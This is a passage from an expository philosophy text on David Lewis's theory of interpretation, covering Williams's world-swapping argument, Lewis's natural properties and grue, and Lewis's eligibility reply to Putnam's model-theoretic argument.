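Williams proves the general result for models with finitely many worlds, and he shows that swapping is only one way to build a rival interpretation. We could also move all of a class's probability onto one of its worlds, or divide it equally among them. Or we could leave Karl's attitudes undefined for anything more specific than a whole class, so that he would have no opinion about whether the strangers suffer.

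The size of the bubble depends on what counts as Karl's evidence and behaviour. If his evidence when he looks at the night sky includes the stars themselves, equivalent worlds must all contain those stars, and the bubble is enormous. If his evidence includes only patterns of colour and shape, and his actions are only inner efforts of will, the bubble shrinks to Karl himself. Either way, his attitudes about something outside the bubble remain open.

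One could avoid the problem by denying that anything exists outside the bubble. Williams compares this with the idealism of the eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley, who held that no objects exist independently of minds. If worlds could differ only in people's experiences and efforts of will, there would be no equivalent worlds to swap. Few philosophers would accept this view to save a theory of interpretation.

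### Would a more realistic model help?

Lewis called the model's simplifications "dire". It leaves out:

- the beliefs, desires and evidence a person has about himself as himself;
- the causal side of acting for reasons;
- intentions;
- changes in basic values;
- limits on people's logical abilities.

Lewis conjectured that even if we put all this back, we could still turn reasonable interpretations into perverse ones that fit just as well. He didn't prove it, and his original argument needs repair for the causal side of action.

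The problem is how to calculate expected utility. Suppose we swap only the worlds in which Karl eats the apple. He then thinks that the strangers are probably suffering if he eats it and probably doing well if he doesn't. The formula used so far comes from evidential decision theory, which weights each outcome by its probability given the action. On this theory, the expected utilities are still 8 and 6.

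Causal decision theorists object that eating an apple does not affect the strangers, so Karl should not treat it as if it did. They use the overall probability that the strangers are suffering, which after this swap is 0.5. The expected utility of eating is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, and that of not eating is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × −2 = 3. Karl still eats, but the expected utilities have changed, and in other cases his choice would change too. If eating while the strangers suffer had originally had a utility of −5 instead of 0, this swap would have lowered the expected utility of eating from 7 to 2.5 and that of not eating from 6 to 3, so Karl would leave the apple.

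Lewis said we could interchange equivalent worlds however we liked. Williams points out that this is false on causal decision theory, which Lewis had defended two years earlier, but shows that we can repair the argument by swapping entire background conditions, such as "the strangers are faring well" and "the strangers are suffering", in the same way for every action open to Karl. The swap in the table already does this, because it exchanges the two conditions whether Karl eats or not. The overall probability that the strangers are suffering becomes 0.8, and causal decision theory again gives 8 and 6. The interpretation that changes only V also still works, because on it Karl's choice is no evidence about the strangers.

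Williams also removes a simplification that isn't on Lewis's list. The model treats evidence as something Karl becomes certain of, but in poor light he might become only 90 per cent sure that the thing in the bowl is an apple. His new beliefs are then a weighted average of those he would have if certain it was an apple and those he would have if certain it wasn't. Since the rival interpretations agree about the probability and average desirability of each class in both cases, they still agree after the averaging. The argument would fail only if experience could directly change Karl's probability that he lives in a bubble, and Williams thinks a theory of evidence that allowed this would be hard to defend.

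Adding intentions makes little difference. An intention to eat the apple should typically cause Karl to eat it, and all three interpretations in the table can give him that intention while disagreeing about his background beliefs and desires. We can deal with beliefs about oneself by sorting possible individuals, instead of possible worlds, into classes. Letting Karl's basic values change over time would give us more to fill in, and so more ways to go wrong, unless we added a rule about how values change.

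Logical limitations are harder to assess, because the proofs assume a perfect reasoner. A detailed theory of human error might favour one interpretation over another, for example if people made more mistakes when reasoning about complicated hypotheses. But Lewis had no such theory, and he wanted to build his constraints from common sense. His conjecture remains unproved, though it is well supported for causation and plausible for most of the rest of his list.

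### Would richer data help?

An interpreter who wanted more information about Karl could most obviously ask what he would do in circumstances that never arise. Elliott argues that any sensible account of Lewis's kind needs these facts. Suppose Karl is afraid of clowns but never sees one. His state counts as fear partly because he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes. Elliott calls facts about what someone would do given different evidence *evidence-counterfactual dispositions*.

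These dispositions exclude many bad interpretations. If Karl never meets a clown, his actual behaviour is compatible with his loving clowns, but his disposition to run from them is much harder to reconcile with that love. Elliott also stresses that fit connects the interpretations of different states. If seeing a clown takes Karl from one state to another, his later beliefs should be his earlier beliefs updated on what he saw. An interpreter therefore can't assign him an unrelated set of beliefs and desires at each moment.

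World-swapping passes both tests. The definition of fit already covers every possible stream of evidence, and we make the swap only once, in the C and V that Karl starts with. His later beliefs then follow by the usual updating, and the swapped interpretation predicts that he runs from the clown exactly when the ordinary interpretation does.

Facts about what Karl would choose from a different set of options do not add much either. Elliott imagines Karl cycling towards someone who is in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes, then to carry on and let the other cyclist go round him, and least of all to stop. If he couldn't change lanes, he might still stop rather than carry on, because he would first have to find out that he couldn't, and he might then conclude that the other cyclist couldn't either. What he would do with fewer options depends on what he would learn, so it is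 another fact about how he responds to evidence.

We could learn much more from Karl's choices if he could choose anything at all. Decision theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, a person's preferences over a rich enough range of options determine his probabilities and utilities. Williams replies that nobody has such a range of choices. For example, we cannot simply choose whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies.

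Suppose God let Karl choose whether the distant strangers suffer. Karl himself would still only be saying yes or no, or giving some other sign. To learn what he wanted for the strangers, we would also have to know what he thought God would do in response, and a swap could change that belief along with the desire.

Looking inside Karl's head does not settle what he believes and desires. Lewis already includes in the data the causal roles of Karl's inner states, and the roles they play at other times, in other circumstances and in other creatures of his kind. If we found something like a sentence in his brain that guided his donations to charity, we would still have to work out whether it meant that the victims should eat or that they should go hungry. Lewis makes this point about a person doing arithmetic, whose brain we could misread as containing instructions for a different operation.

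A finer map of the brain might reveal separate parts for separate beliefs, which would give us more to interpret. But Elliott notes that Lewis took the whole system of beliefs and desires as his basic unit, because common sense offers little guidance on how it divides. Comparing Karl with other people doesn't help either, because we can apply the same swap to everyone. The state we ordinarily call concern for strangers would then count as ill will in the whole population.

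### Are the rival interpretations really different?

Since Lewis treats contents as labels for causal roles, someone might say that the ordinary and swapped interpretations are two ways of labelling the same state. Elliott extends his comparison with temperature to Lewis's additional constraints. He says causal roles alone don't determine which contents to assign, just as relations between temperatures don't fix the zero and unit of a scale.

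The comparison explains why we need more constraints, but the choice between these interpretations, unlike the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, is not a matter of convenience. If the strangers are faring well, Karl's belief about them is mostly accurate on the ordinary interpretation and badly mistaken on the swapped one. The interpretations also differ on whether he would be getting what he wants. Unless we accept that there is no fact about whether Karl wishes other people well, something besides fit has to determine which interpretation is correct.

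Lewis's 1974 Principle of Charity would count against the swapped interpretation, because it gives Karl a basic desire for strangers to suffer, which we don't share. The argument therefore shows that ruling out such interpretations depends heavily on the largely unstated judgements behind Charity about which beliefs and values are reasonable. It doesn't show that every constraint on Lewis's original list leaves Karl's mind open. In 1983 Lewis made some of these judgements explicit by including in charity a presumption that people's beliefs and desires concern fairly natural properties.

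## What makes one property more natural than another?

When Lewis calls a property natural, he means that the things that have it objectively resemble one another, as pieces of silver do. He does not mean that it occurs in nature or that people had no part in producing it. He needed a way to single out the natural properties because he counted far more things as properties than most people would.

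### Too many properties

For Lewis, a property is a class of things, and a thing has the property by being a member of the class. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones. Any class counts as a property, however unrelated its members, so Karl's left shoe, the planet Neptune and a certain sparrow share a property that nothing else has.

With so many properties, we can't measure how alike two things are by counting the properties they share. Suppose the world contained only a silver coin, a silver spoon, a lettuce leaf and a shoe. These four things form sixteen classes, including the empty class. The coin and the spoon belong together to four of the classes: the two alone, the two with the leaf, the two with the shoe, and all four. But the coin and the shoe also belong together to exactly four classes, and so does every other pair.

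Lewis makes the same point about all actual and possible things. Any two of them, whether perfect duplicates or completely unlike, share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so properties, he writes, "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well".

Lewis still wanted to keep all these properties. In the sentence "humility is a virtue", the word "humility" has to stand for something, and a short list of scientific properties would not include it. The propositions that Karl believes are also classes of worlds. So in 1983 Lewis kept the abundant properties but distinguished a small elite of natural ones from all the others.

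### The elite

The best-known example of a less natural property is grue, which Nelson Goodman invented. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. An emerald does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit the evidence, but the second implies that any emeralds nobody examines before 2100 are blue. Green things look alike in colour, whereas grue things include both a green leaf examined today and a blue stone that will stay underground until 2200.

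Green itself is not a perfectly natural property. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) ranks the silver things above the metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. He adds that even the grue things are an elite class compared with the countless utterly miscellaneous classes. The perfectly natural properties, which rank highest, are those of fundamental physics, such as mass, charge and quark colour (which is unrelated to ordinary colour).

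Lewis allowed three accounts of what makes a property perfectly natural. One relies on universals, which he took from David Armstrong. A universal is wholly present in each thing that has it, so two electrons with the same charge literally have something in common. Armstrong accepted only the universals needed to explain how things resemble one another and what they can cause, and rejected others such as *grue*, *golden or wooden* and *owned by Fred*. On this account, a property is perfectly natural if the things that have it are exactly the things that share a single universal. Armstrong had no universal for *metallic* either, but every metal thing has one of a group of closely related universals, so being metallic is natural to a lesser degree.

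People who don't believe in universals could start from resemblance instead. It isn't enough to know which pairs of things resemble each other. A red wooden cube resembles a red metal ball in colour, the metal ball resembles a blue wooden ball in shape, and the blue ball resembles the cube in material, but no one feature unites all three. Lewis therefore uses a relation that can hold among any number of things:

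x₁, x₂, … resemble one another and do not likewise resemble any of y₁, y₂, …

A class is perfectly natural if we can choose the ys so that adding a thing z to its members preserves this relation exactly when z was already a member. For the class of silver things, the ys could be everything that isn't silver.

The remaining option is that some classes are natural and nothing further explains why. Lewis was not sure that this differs from starting with resemblance, since we can define each in terms of the other. He did not choose among the three accounts.

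Some philosophers reject every account of what makes a property natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, they think the distinction between natural and other properties projects human concerns and purposes onto the world. Lewis thought that anyone who treats all properties alike would struggle to describe what physicists do. Physicists discovered, for example, that neutrinos are not all alike. They learned that a natural property distinguishes some neutrinos from others, which is more than learning that neutrinos belong to different classes, since we already knew that about any two things. A sceptic might reply that this property stands out only because of its place in physicists' theories. We would then need to ask whether those theories themselves depend on natural properties.

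### Laws and the one-axiom problem

Lewis had several uses for natural properties before he applied them to meaning. An ideal copying machine would make a perfect duplicate of a page, yet the page and its copy would differ in many properties, such as where they are and who might own them. Lewis could say that they are duplicates because they match in their perfectly natural properties.

Lewis also used natural properties to state materialism. He formulated it as the claim that any two physically identical worlds are exactly alike, provided neither contains natural properties foreign to our world. The restriction is needed because a materialist can admit that some possible world matches ours physically but also contains ghosts. Such a world would contain foreign natural properties, so the restriction excludes it.

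Lewis's best case concerns laws of nature. Suppose every coin Karl ever owns was minted in an even-numbered year. This generalisation is true, but it is an accident, not a law. To explain the difference, Lewis compares all the true systems of statements about the world. A good system is simple and informative, but these virtues usually conflict, since an encyclopedia of every fact is informative but very long. The laws are the generalisations that belong to the system that best balances the two.

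The competition breaks down if we can use any vocabulary we like. Take any system S, however complicated, and invent a predicate F that is true of all and only the things in worlds where S holds. We can then replace S with a single axiom:

for every x, x is F.

If everything in our world is F, then S holds in our world, so the axiom "everything is F" implies everything that S implies. If we did this with a system that contains every truth, the result would be as simple and as informative as possible. It would be the best system, and the generalisation about Karl's coins would become a law.

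Lewis's remedy is to require that the basic terms in the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties. F does not, and it would no longer be brief if we spelled it out in terms that do. This also explains why physicists discover natural properties and laws together. For example, they posited quark colours in order to posit the laws in which those properties appear. Lewis concedes that he has not said what makes one formulation simpler than another. He calls this problem difficult and unsolved, but thinks it would be insoluble without a privileged vocabulary.

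The argument shows that Lewis's theory of laws needs a privileged vocabulary, but something other than natural properties might supply it. Meacham and Eddon (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, compare several versions of the theory that avoid perfectly natural properties. They also propose a systematic way to remove these properties from Lewis's accounts of duplication, causation, reference and other matters.

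One could, for instance, compare systems in the vocabulary that scientists use. This would exclude F, but the laws would then depend partly on scientists' choice of words. That is hard to accept if we think the same laws held before there were any scientists. If a revision like this works, we can no longer argue that we must believe in natural properties to make sense of laws, and Lewis's use of them in interpretation would need a separate defence.

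### Degrees of naturalness

Charity, as Lewis revised it in 1983, requires degrees of naturalness and not just a list of perfectly natural properties, since people mostly think about things like food and neighbours. In 1984 Lewis suggested that "chains of definability" connect less natural properties to the most natural ones, and that a property is less natural the longer its chain. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, state the idea as a rule: one property is more natural than another if and only if it has a definition in terms of perfectly natural properties that is simpler than any such definition of the other. A definition here is any expression that gives necessary and sufficient conditions for having the property.

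We can illustrate the rule by pretending that three predicates express perfectly natural properties: G for green, B for blue, and E for "someone examines it before 2100". Each predicate and each logical word counts as one symbol.

| Property | Definition | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Green | G | 1 |
| Grue | (E and G) or (not E and B) | 8 |

Goodman showed that we can reverse the result. Let "bleen" apply to things that are blue if someone examines them before 2100 and green if nobody does. If we start with "grue" and "bleen" as basic predicates, grue has length 1 and green becomes "(E and grue) or (not E and bleen)", which has length 8. We therefore can't use definition length to show that green is more natural than grue unless we already know which properties belong in the basic vocabulary.

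The basic vocabulary is really that of physics, in which colours need long definitions. Suppose that green and blue each take 1,000 symbols to define, and that E takes 5,000 because it involves people, calendars and the act of examining. The definition of grue uses E twice, green and blue once each, and four logical words, for a total of 12,004 symbols. Unless there is a much shorter way to define grue, green is more natural than grue. Most properties are less natural than either, because they are classes whose members follow no pattern and so have no finite definition.

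### Cats, pencils and the choice of language

By this measure, the properties of being a cat, a stick or a star are less natural than quark colour, because their definitions in terms of physics are very long. Yet, as Lewis noticed, people had words for them long before they had any for quark colour. He answered that the correct interpretation of a language is the one that does best overall, and that it can assign less natural meanings where people's use of their words supports those meanings.

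That explains how people can have a word for cats, but the ranking itself still looks odd. The property of being either negatively charged or more massive than a proton has a short definition, so it counts as far more natural than being a cat. Yet an electron and a mountain both have this property, and they have much less in common than any two cats do. Some philosophers have proposed other measures for theories of meaning, partly because of cases like this.

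The length of a definition also depends on the language we write it in. Dorr and Hawthorne point out that if the language contains names for properties and the word "instantiates", we can define any property in two words, as "instantiates P". If we ban names, we may be unable to define some ordinary properties, such as living in Oxford. We also have to decide whether "or" should add more to a definition's length than "and", and whether a long but repetitive definition should count as simple.

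Even the choice of basic predicates can seem arbitrary. In topology, which studies continuity and boundaries, we can take "open region" as basic and define a closed region as whatever remains when we remove an open one from the space. We could equally well do the reverse. In ordinary geometry, Alfred Tarski started with two relations, a point lying between two others and two distances being equal. Mario Pieri needed only the relation that holds when two points are equally far from a third.

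It would be surprising if only one of these were perfectly natural. Dorr and Hawthorne suggest that "perfectly natural" may be vague in such cases, so that neither answer is definitely right. This would barely affect the comparison of green with grue, where the difference in naturalness is large, but it could leave many closer comparisons unsettled.

### Is there a single ranking?

Lewis wanted a single ranking of properties by naturalness to serve many purposes. Dorr and Hawthorne identify eleven of his claims about this ranking, including that the perfectly natural properties determine everything else about the world, that they are independent of one another, and that more natural properties do more to make things alike and are easier to refer to. Dorr and Hawthorne take no side on whether natural properties exist, and suggest that both sides should ask how many of these claims could be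 true of the same ranking.

Several of the claims conflict. For example, *not golden* is only one symbol longer than *golden*, so the two are almost equally natural if naturalness depends on length of definition. But golden things resemble one another, while things that are not golden, such as clouds and violins, often don't, so *golden* is much more natural if naturalness depends on resemblance.

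We can't avoid this by measuring resemblance directly, for instance by how dissimilar two things with the property could be. Negatively charged grue things are all negatively charged, so no two of them can be more dissimilar than the most dissimilar pair of negatively charged things. By this measure, being both negatively charged and grue would be at least as natural as being negatively charged.

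Mass causes a different conflict. Two particles that differ in mass don't seem to be perfect duplicates, which is a reason to count each exact mass, such as 4.183748 grams, as a perfectly natural property. But nothing can have two exact masses at once, so these properties are not fully independent. A law relating mass to force would also need a separate clause for each exact mass, so it would not be simple. We could instead treat relations as perfectly natural, such as one object's mass lying between those of two others, but then particles that differ in mass might count as duplicates.

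Other philosophers have added to the roles that naturalness is meant to play. Theodore Sider's book *Writing the Book of the World*, which Dorr and Hawthorne discuss, applies a similar notion to logical vocabulary as well as to properties. Sider also holds that it is better in itself to think in terms that match the world's structure. Dorr and Hawthorne have some sympathy with the idea that knowing whether neutrinos have mass is worth more than knowing the contents of a telephone directory, but they don't see why a person's choice of terms should have value in itself. Thompson (2015), in *Is Naturalness Natural?*, argues that being perfectly natural is not itself a very natural property, although we would expect it to be if natural properties are the ones that matter.

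In *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Weatherson separates metaphysical naturalness from epistemic naturalness, which raises the doubt that most directly affects interpretation. Metaphysically natural properties make things objectively alike and appear in the laws of nature. Epistemically natural properties are ones we can reasonably generalise about from a sample, without first learning that they are suitable for generalising. Colours are not very metaphysically natural, yet after seeing many green emeralds we can reasonably conclude that all emeralds are green. Being an electron is highly metaphysically natural, but Weatherson doubts that we could reasonably infer one electron's mass from another's unless we already knew that electrons form a natural kind.

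Dorr and Hawthorne reply that this argument assumes too simple a link between natural properties and good reasoning. They would look instead at the naturalness of a person's whole assignment of probabilities, and they suggest that the trouble with electrons may lie in how we think about them rather than in the property. Their proposal might preserve a single ranking, but they only sketch it. If Weatherson is right, Lewis's success with laws does not support his use of naturalness in charity, because charity concerns what it is reasonable for Karl to believe and so needs the epistemic ranking.

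## How does eligibility answer Putnam's model-theoretic argument?

Lewis's reply to Hilary Putnam is the best-known use of natural properties in the theory of meaning. In the late 1970s Putnam argued that an ideal theory could not be false. *The Limits of Realism* (Button 2013) describes an ideal theory as one that would predict all our observations, explain them without fault, and be simple and beautiful.

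Most people suppose that even a theory like this might be false. The world might have come into existence five minutes ago, complete with fossils and memories, or we might be brains in vats whose experiences come from a computer. Putnam thought this supposition made no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) presents his argument as a dilemma for realists, who hold that the world is the way it is whatever anyone thinks about it. They must accept either that a theory could pass every conceivable test and still be false, or that words like "cat" are massively indeterminate. Putnam considered both options absurd, and he rejected this kind of realism because he thought it implied that such words are indeterminate.

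Lewis found Putnam's conclusion incredible and treated the argument as a paradox, in which we know something has gone wrong before we can say what. He warned that he might have misunderstood Putnam. He also argued on Putnam's terms, interpreting language directly rather than through beliefs and desires, so his reply may not be the theory of language he preferred.

### From Jack the Ripper to the whole language

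Suppose a detective announces that Jack the Ripper committed certain murders, lived in a certain street and owned a certain knife. Everyone already understands the words "murder", "street" and "knife", so the new name "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever fits the description. Lewis calls this account of reference descriptivism, and it is local when it explains a few new terms using older ones.

Lewis thought that local descriptivism, with some refinements, was a substantial part of the truth about reference:

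- The description need not fit perfectly, as with Lewis's definitions of mental terms.
- Two candidates may fit about equally well, and then the term refers indeterminately to both. Lewis cites Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newton's physics, for which relativity offers two candidates.
- The description can mention causes. Karl may be unable to tell a beech from an elm, but he can think of beeches as the trees that gave rise to his use of the word "beech".
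- Several terms can get their referents together, as mental terms do. A detective who blames a couple could introduce "Jack the Ripper" and "Jill the Slasher" at once.

This leaves open how the older words got their referents. One possible answer, which Lewis calls global descriptivism, extends the last point to all our words: they got their referents together, and there is no older vocabulary, except perhaps logical words like "not" and "every". On this view, the correct interpretation of our language is whichever one makes our total theory of the world true, or nearly true. If several interpretations do this equally well, all of them are correct.

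### Exchanging the cat and the cherry

The difficulty is that far too many interpretations make a theory true. Take a world that contains only a cat, a mat, a cherry and a tree. The cat is on the mat, and the cherry has fallen off the tree. We can build a second interpretation by exchanging the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the exchange |
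|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "the mat" | the mat | the tree |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the cat |
| "the tree" | the tree | the mat |
| "is on" | relates the cat to the mat, and nothing else | relates the cherry to the tree, and nothing else |

On the second interpretation, "the cat is on the mat" is true because the cherry bears the new relation to the tree. "The cherry is on the tree" is still false because the cat doesn't bear the new relation to the mat.

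The same method works for any collection of things, which logicians call a domain. Let π be a rule that sends each thing in the domain to one thing in the domain, never sends two things to the same place, and reaches everything. If a name originally referred to a, let it now refer to π(a). If a predicate R originally applied to a and b, in that order, let it now apply to π(a) and π(b), and to no other pairs. Then

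R applies to (a, b) on the old interpretation if and only if R applies to (π(a), π(b)) on the new one.

Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. So does every sentence built with "not", "and" or "or", because its truth value depends only on those of its parts. "Everything is F" is true if F applies to everything in the domain. Since π maps something to each thing in the domain, the new F applies to everything exactly when the old F did. So no sentence changes its truth value, however complicated.

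Four things, each with its own name, already give us 24 interpretations, including the ordinary one. Ten things give us 3,628,800.

### Why almost any theory comes out true

So far we have assumed that the theory was true to begin with. Putnam's conclusion requires the stronger result that a theory comes out true whatever the world is like.

Suppose Karl's total theory is that there are three gods, Zeus, Hera and Apollo, that Zeus rules the other two, and that nobody else rules anybody. The world contains no gods, only a pebble, a spoon and a shoe. We can let "Zeus" refer to the pebble, "Hera" to the spoon and "Apollo" to the shoe, and let "god" apply to all three. "Rules" can stand for a relation that the pebble bears to the spoon and the shoe, and that holds in no other case. Such a relation exists because, on Lewis's abundant conception, any class of ordered pairs is a relation. Karl's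 theory is true on this interpretation.

In general, if a theory is consistent, there is some collection of things, real or imaginary, that it would correctly describe. If the world has enough things in it, we can replace each member of the collection with a different real thing and interpret the theory's predicates as applying to the replacements just as they applied to the originals. Global descriptivism counts the resulting interpretation as correct, so a total theory can be false only if it contradicts itself or requires more things than there are.

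This result does not depend on the theory being ideal. As Lewis points out, global descriptivism makes it just as hard for our present, imperfect theory to be false. He suggests that Putnam may have had in mind a version in which words refer to whatever would make some future, perfected theory true. Similarly, a detective could use "Jack the Ripper" to mean whoever fits the description detectives would arrive at if they kept improving it forever.

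M. H. A. Newman used the idea behind Putnam's argument in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had claimed that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with enough members can have any structure we like, so Russell's claim would leave us knowing only how many things there are. Button traces related arguments back to Gottlob Frege in 1893.

Accounts of Putnam's argument, such as the one in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often treat the Skolem-Löwenheim theorem as central. The theorem implies that if a theory in standard first-order logic is true of some infinite collection, it is also true of infinite collections of other sizes. Lewis thinks the argument barely needs the theorem, which adds only that any infinite world is large enough for the replacement. Even without it, the argument implies that we can be wrong only about how many things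 there are in the world, which is incredible enough. Button agrees that the argument depends only on elementary considerations.

### Adding constraints

An ideal theory already includes all our observation reports, so any interpretation that makes the theory true makes those reports true too. We therefore can't answer Putnam by also requiring an interpretation to make them true. Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, concludes that the realist still has to explain what else would make an interpretation the intended one.

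We could also insist that an interpretation preserve the circumstances in which our sentences would be true. Putnam answered by exchanging what words refer to separately in each possible world. "The cat is on the mat" is then true in exactly the same worlds as under the original interpretation, although "the cat" may refer to a cherry in one world and a teapot in another. Vann McGee objected that a name should refer to the same thing in every world where that thing exists. This requirement excludes many of Putnam's exchanges, but it doesn't explain how the name came to refer to one thing and not another in the actual world.

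A causal constraint looks more promising. Perhaps a word must refer to things with the right causal connection to its use, since cats often cause people to say "cat" and cherries seldom do. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory". He argued that a philosopher who proposes the constraint only adds a sentence to our total theory, such as "cats cause people to say 'cat'", and that we can reinterpret this sentence too. If the new interpretation swaps cats with cherries but leaves people's utterances unchanged, "cause" stands for a relation that cherries bear to utterances of "cat". The added sentence is then true, although "cat" still refers to cherries. The same reply seems to work against any constraint.

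Lewis answers that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. In Lewis's terms, an interpretation must conform to the constraint itself, not merely satisfy the theory that describes it. The proposed constraint was that "cat" must refer to things that really cause people to use the word. An interpretation doesn't meet it by giving "cause" a new meaning that makes a sentence about causes true. Similarly, if a sign in a lift correctly gives its limit as 500 kilograms and we redefine "kilogram" as a heavier unit, the stated limit goes up, but the cable still breaks under the same load.

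Lewis thought people might doubt this distinction for two reasons. One comes from the rules of debate. If Karl explains how words get determinate referents, a sceptic can ask how the words in his explanation got theirs. Karl loses if he repeats himself, and if he says something new, the sceptic can ask again. Lewis concluded that Karl can lose the debate even if his original explanation is correct and his words have determinate referents for exactly the reason he gave.

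The other reason is more serious. Language is a human convention, so it seems that any rule about reference must hold because we adopted it. In Putnam's words, "we interpret our languages or nothing does". But we would have to say or think something to adopt a rule, and our words and thoughts would have no determinate meaning until the rule was in force. Lewis compares this to lifting ourselves by our own bootstraps. He agrees that we can't do it, but he is sure that our words have fairly determinate meanings, so he infers that at least one constraint on reference holds without our having established it.

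Like his 1974 credo, this reasoning supports the claim that some further constraint exists, but it doesn't tell us what the constraint is.

### Why not causation?

If we accept Lewis's distinction, a causal constraint would escape Putnam's reply as well as any other constraint. Lewis preferred a different constraint because he thought causal theories of reference worked often but not always. Sometimes a description matters more than a causal connection, and sometimes the two pick out different referents.

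He therefore wanted to put causation into the descriptions. Karl, for example, conceives of beeches as the trees that led to his use of the word "beech". This handles the cases in which causal theories succeed, and it lets causal descriptions work together with other descriptions. But descriptions of causes are part of our total theory, so they can't supply the constraint that Putnam's argument shows to be missing.

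Button mentions two further limits on a causal constraint. If numbers exist, they don't cause anything, so we could swap them with one another without disturbing any causal connection. It is also hard to say which causal connections count. When Karl says "cat", the causes include the cat, the light reflecting off its fur, and whoever taught him the word.

Lewis adds that even a successful causal constraint would need natural properties, because he thinks causation depends on laws and laws depend on natural properties.

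### Restricting the candidates

The constraint Lewis chose comes from G. H. Merrill, who suggested in 1980 that realists should adopt it, although he was not a realist himself. It concerns the things we refer to, since some things and classes are better suited than others to be referents. Lewis calls this suitability "eligibility".

In the simplest version, every property is either natural or not. A class is eligible to be assigned to a predicate only if its members are exactly the things in the domain that share some natural property, and similarly for relations. An interpretation is eligible if it assigns every predicate an eligible class or relation. The correct interpretations are the eligible ones that make the ideal theory true.

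A small example shows why truth is no longer guaranteed. Take the world of the silver coin, the silver spoon, the lettuce leaf and the shoe, and suppose that its only natural properties are being silver, being green and being leather. Karl's theory is:

some Fs are Gs, and some Fs are not Gs.

If F and G can stand for any of the sixteen classes of these things, there are 16 × 16 = 256 interpretations, and 110 of them make the theory true. For instance, F could apply to the coin and the shoe, and G to the coin alone. But only three classes are eligible: the coin and the spoon, the leaf alone, and the shoe alone. No two of them overlap, so none of the nine eligible interpretations makes the theory true. Karl's theory is therefore false, even though it is consistent and the world has enough things in it.

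What Karl says could have been true if someone had painted the coin green. The class of green things would then have contained the coin and the leaf. With F for silver and G for green, the coin would have been an F that is G, and the spoon an F that isn't. With this interpretation, whether Karl is right depends on what the world is like and not only on its size.

The constraint also counts against the exchange of cats with cherries. Cherries form about as natural a class as cats do, but the exchange gives other words less natural meanings. "Animal" would apply to dogs, horses and cherries but not to cats, and "is on" would stand for a relation that nobody could describe without a list of exceptions. Eligibility therefore has to apply to a whole interpretation rather than word by word.

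Names need eligible referents as well. Lewis's example is a cat called Bruce. A cat-shaped portion of matter, made up of whatever air and dust is there, always follows a few steps behind Bruce. Bruce is the better candidate for a name because density and chemical composition change abruptly at his edges but not at the edges of the other portion. Bruce also has many more effects.

### Balancing eligibility against truth

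The simple version is too strict if only perfectly natural properties are eligible, because we would have no words for cats or puddles. Lewis considers extending eligibility to every property that has a finite definition in perfectly natural terms, but he thinks this would admit so many unnatural properties that Putnam's problem might return.

He therefore makes eligibility a matter of degree and balances it against the truth of our theory. The correct interpretation is the one with the best balance of the two, which explains how people can be wrong. Suppose Karl, who knows no chemistry, accepts 100 sentences containing the word "gold", and three of them are about a lump of fool's gold in his drawer. All 100 are true if "gold" applies to that lump as well as to all gold, but only 97 are true if it applies just to gold. Under global descriptivism, the first interpretation is better because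 it makes all of Karl's sentences true. On Lewis's view, the second interpretation's greater naturalness can outweigh the loss of three truths, so that Karl has a false belief about his lump.

The balance can also favour an unnatural referent. We use the word "grue" according to Goodman's explicit definition. Interpreting it as "green" or "blue" would make much of what philosophers have said about it false. Lewis thinks an interpretation loses something by assigning grue to a word, but here the loss is worth it.

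Lewis doesn't specify how to weigh the two considerations against each other and accepts that the weighting is vague, so some indeterminacy remains. Quine's "gavagai" is an example, since Lewis thinks brief stages of rabbits and undetached rabbit parts are only slightly less eligible than rabbits, if at all. He considers this tolerable because the rival interpretations have much in common, and all concern the rabbit in front of the speaker. On Putnam's argument, by contrast, "rabbit" could refer to practically anything.

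It is less clear that eligibility confines the indeterminacy to such cases. Button sees no guarantee that exactly one interpretation of our best theory will be the most eligible. Two quite different sets of elite properties might each be enough to describe the world completely, and he finds it mysterious what determines how elite a property is.

Logical words cause another problem. In his simple version, Lewis assumes that they already have their ordinary meanings, but he notes elsewhere that Putnam had no right to treat them as special. Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate* discusses Williams's way of exploiting this. We leave every predicate with its natural meaning and reinterpret "everything" to cover only some of what exists. If we use the Skolem-Löwenheim theorem to choose those things, all our sentences keep their truth values. The theorem, which Putnam's original argument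 did not need, matters here because the new interpretation gives the predicates exactly the same natural properties as before.

One could reply that an arbitrary restriction on "everything" is unnatural and should count against an interpretation that imposes it. This reply extends naturalness from predicates to logical words, as Sider proposed. Sud argues that we have to extend it because otherwise, given modest assumptions about our language, the meanings of predicates become radically indeterminate too. If he is right, Lewis's reply needs more natural distinctions than the properties and relations of physics provide.

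### Does Lewis beg the question?

Putnam called talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding", and grouped it with theories on which the mind grasps its objects by supernatural means. Lewis thought the view was no worse for sounding medieval, and that modern physics supported it, since physicists claim to discover elite properties.

Lewis was also puzzled that Putnam's argument spared supernatural theories of reference, which Putnam rejected only as unscientific. If "just more theory" is a good reply to the claim that we refer to a cat because we see and hold her, it should be an equally good reply to the claim that we refer to her by a sixth sense. Perhaps Putnam exempted supernatural theories because they don't make reference depend on our stipulations. But Lewis denies that natural constraints depend on our stipulations, so he can claim the same exemption.

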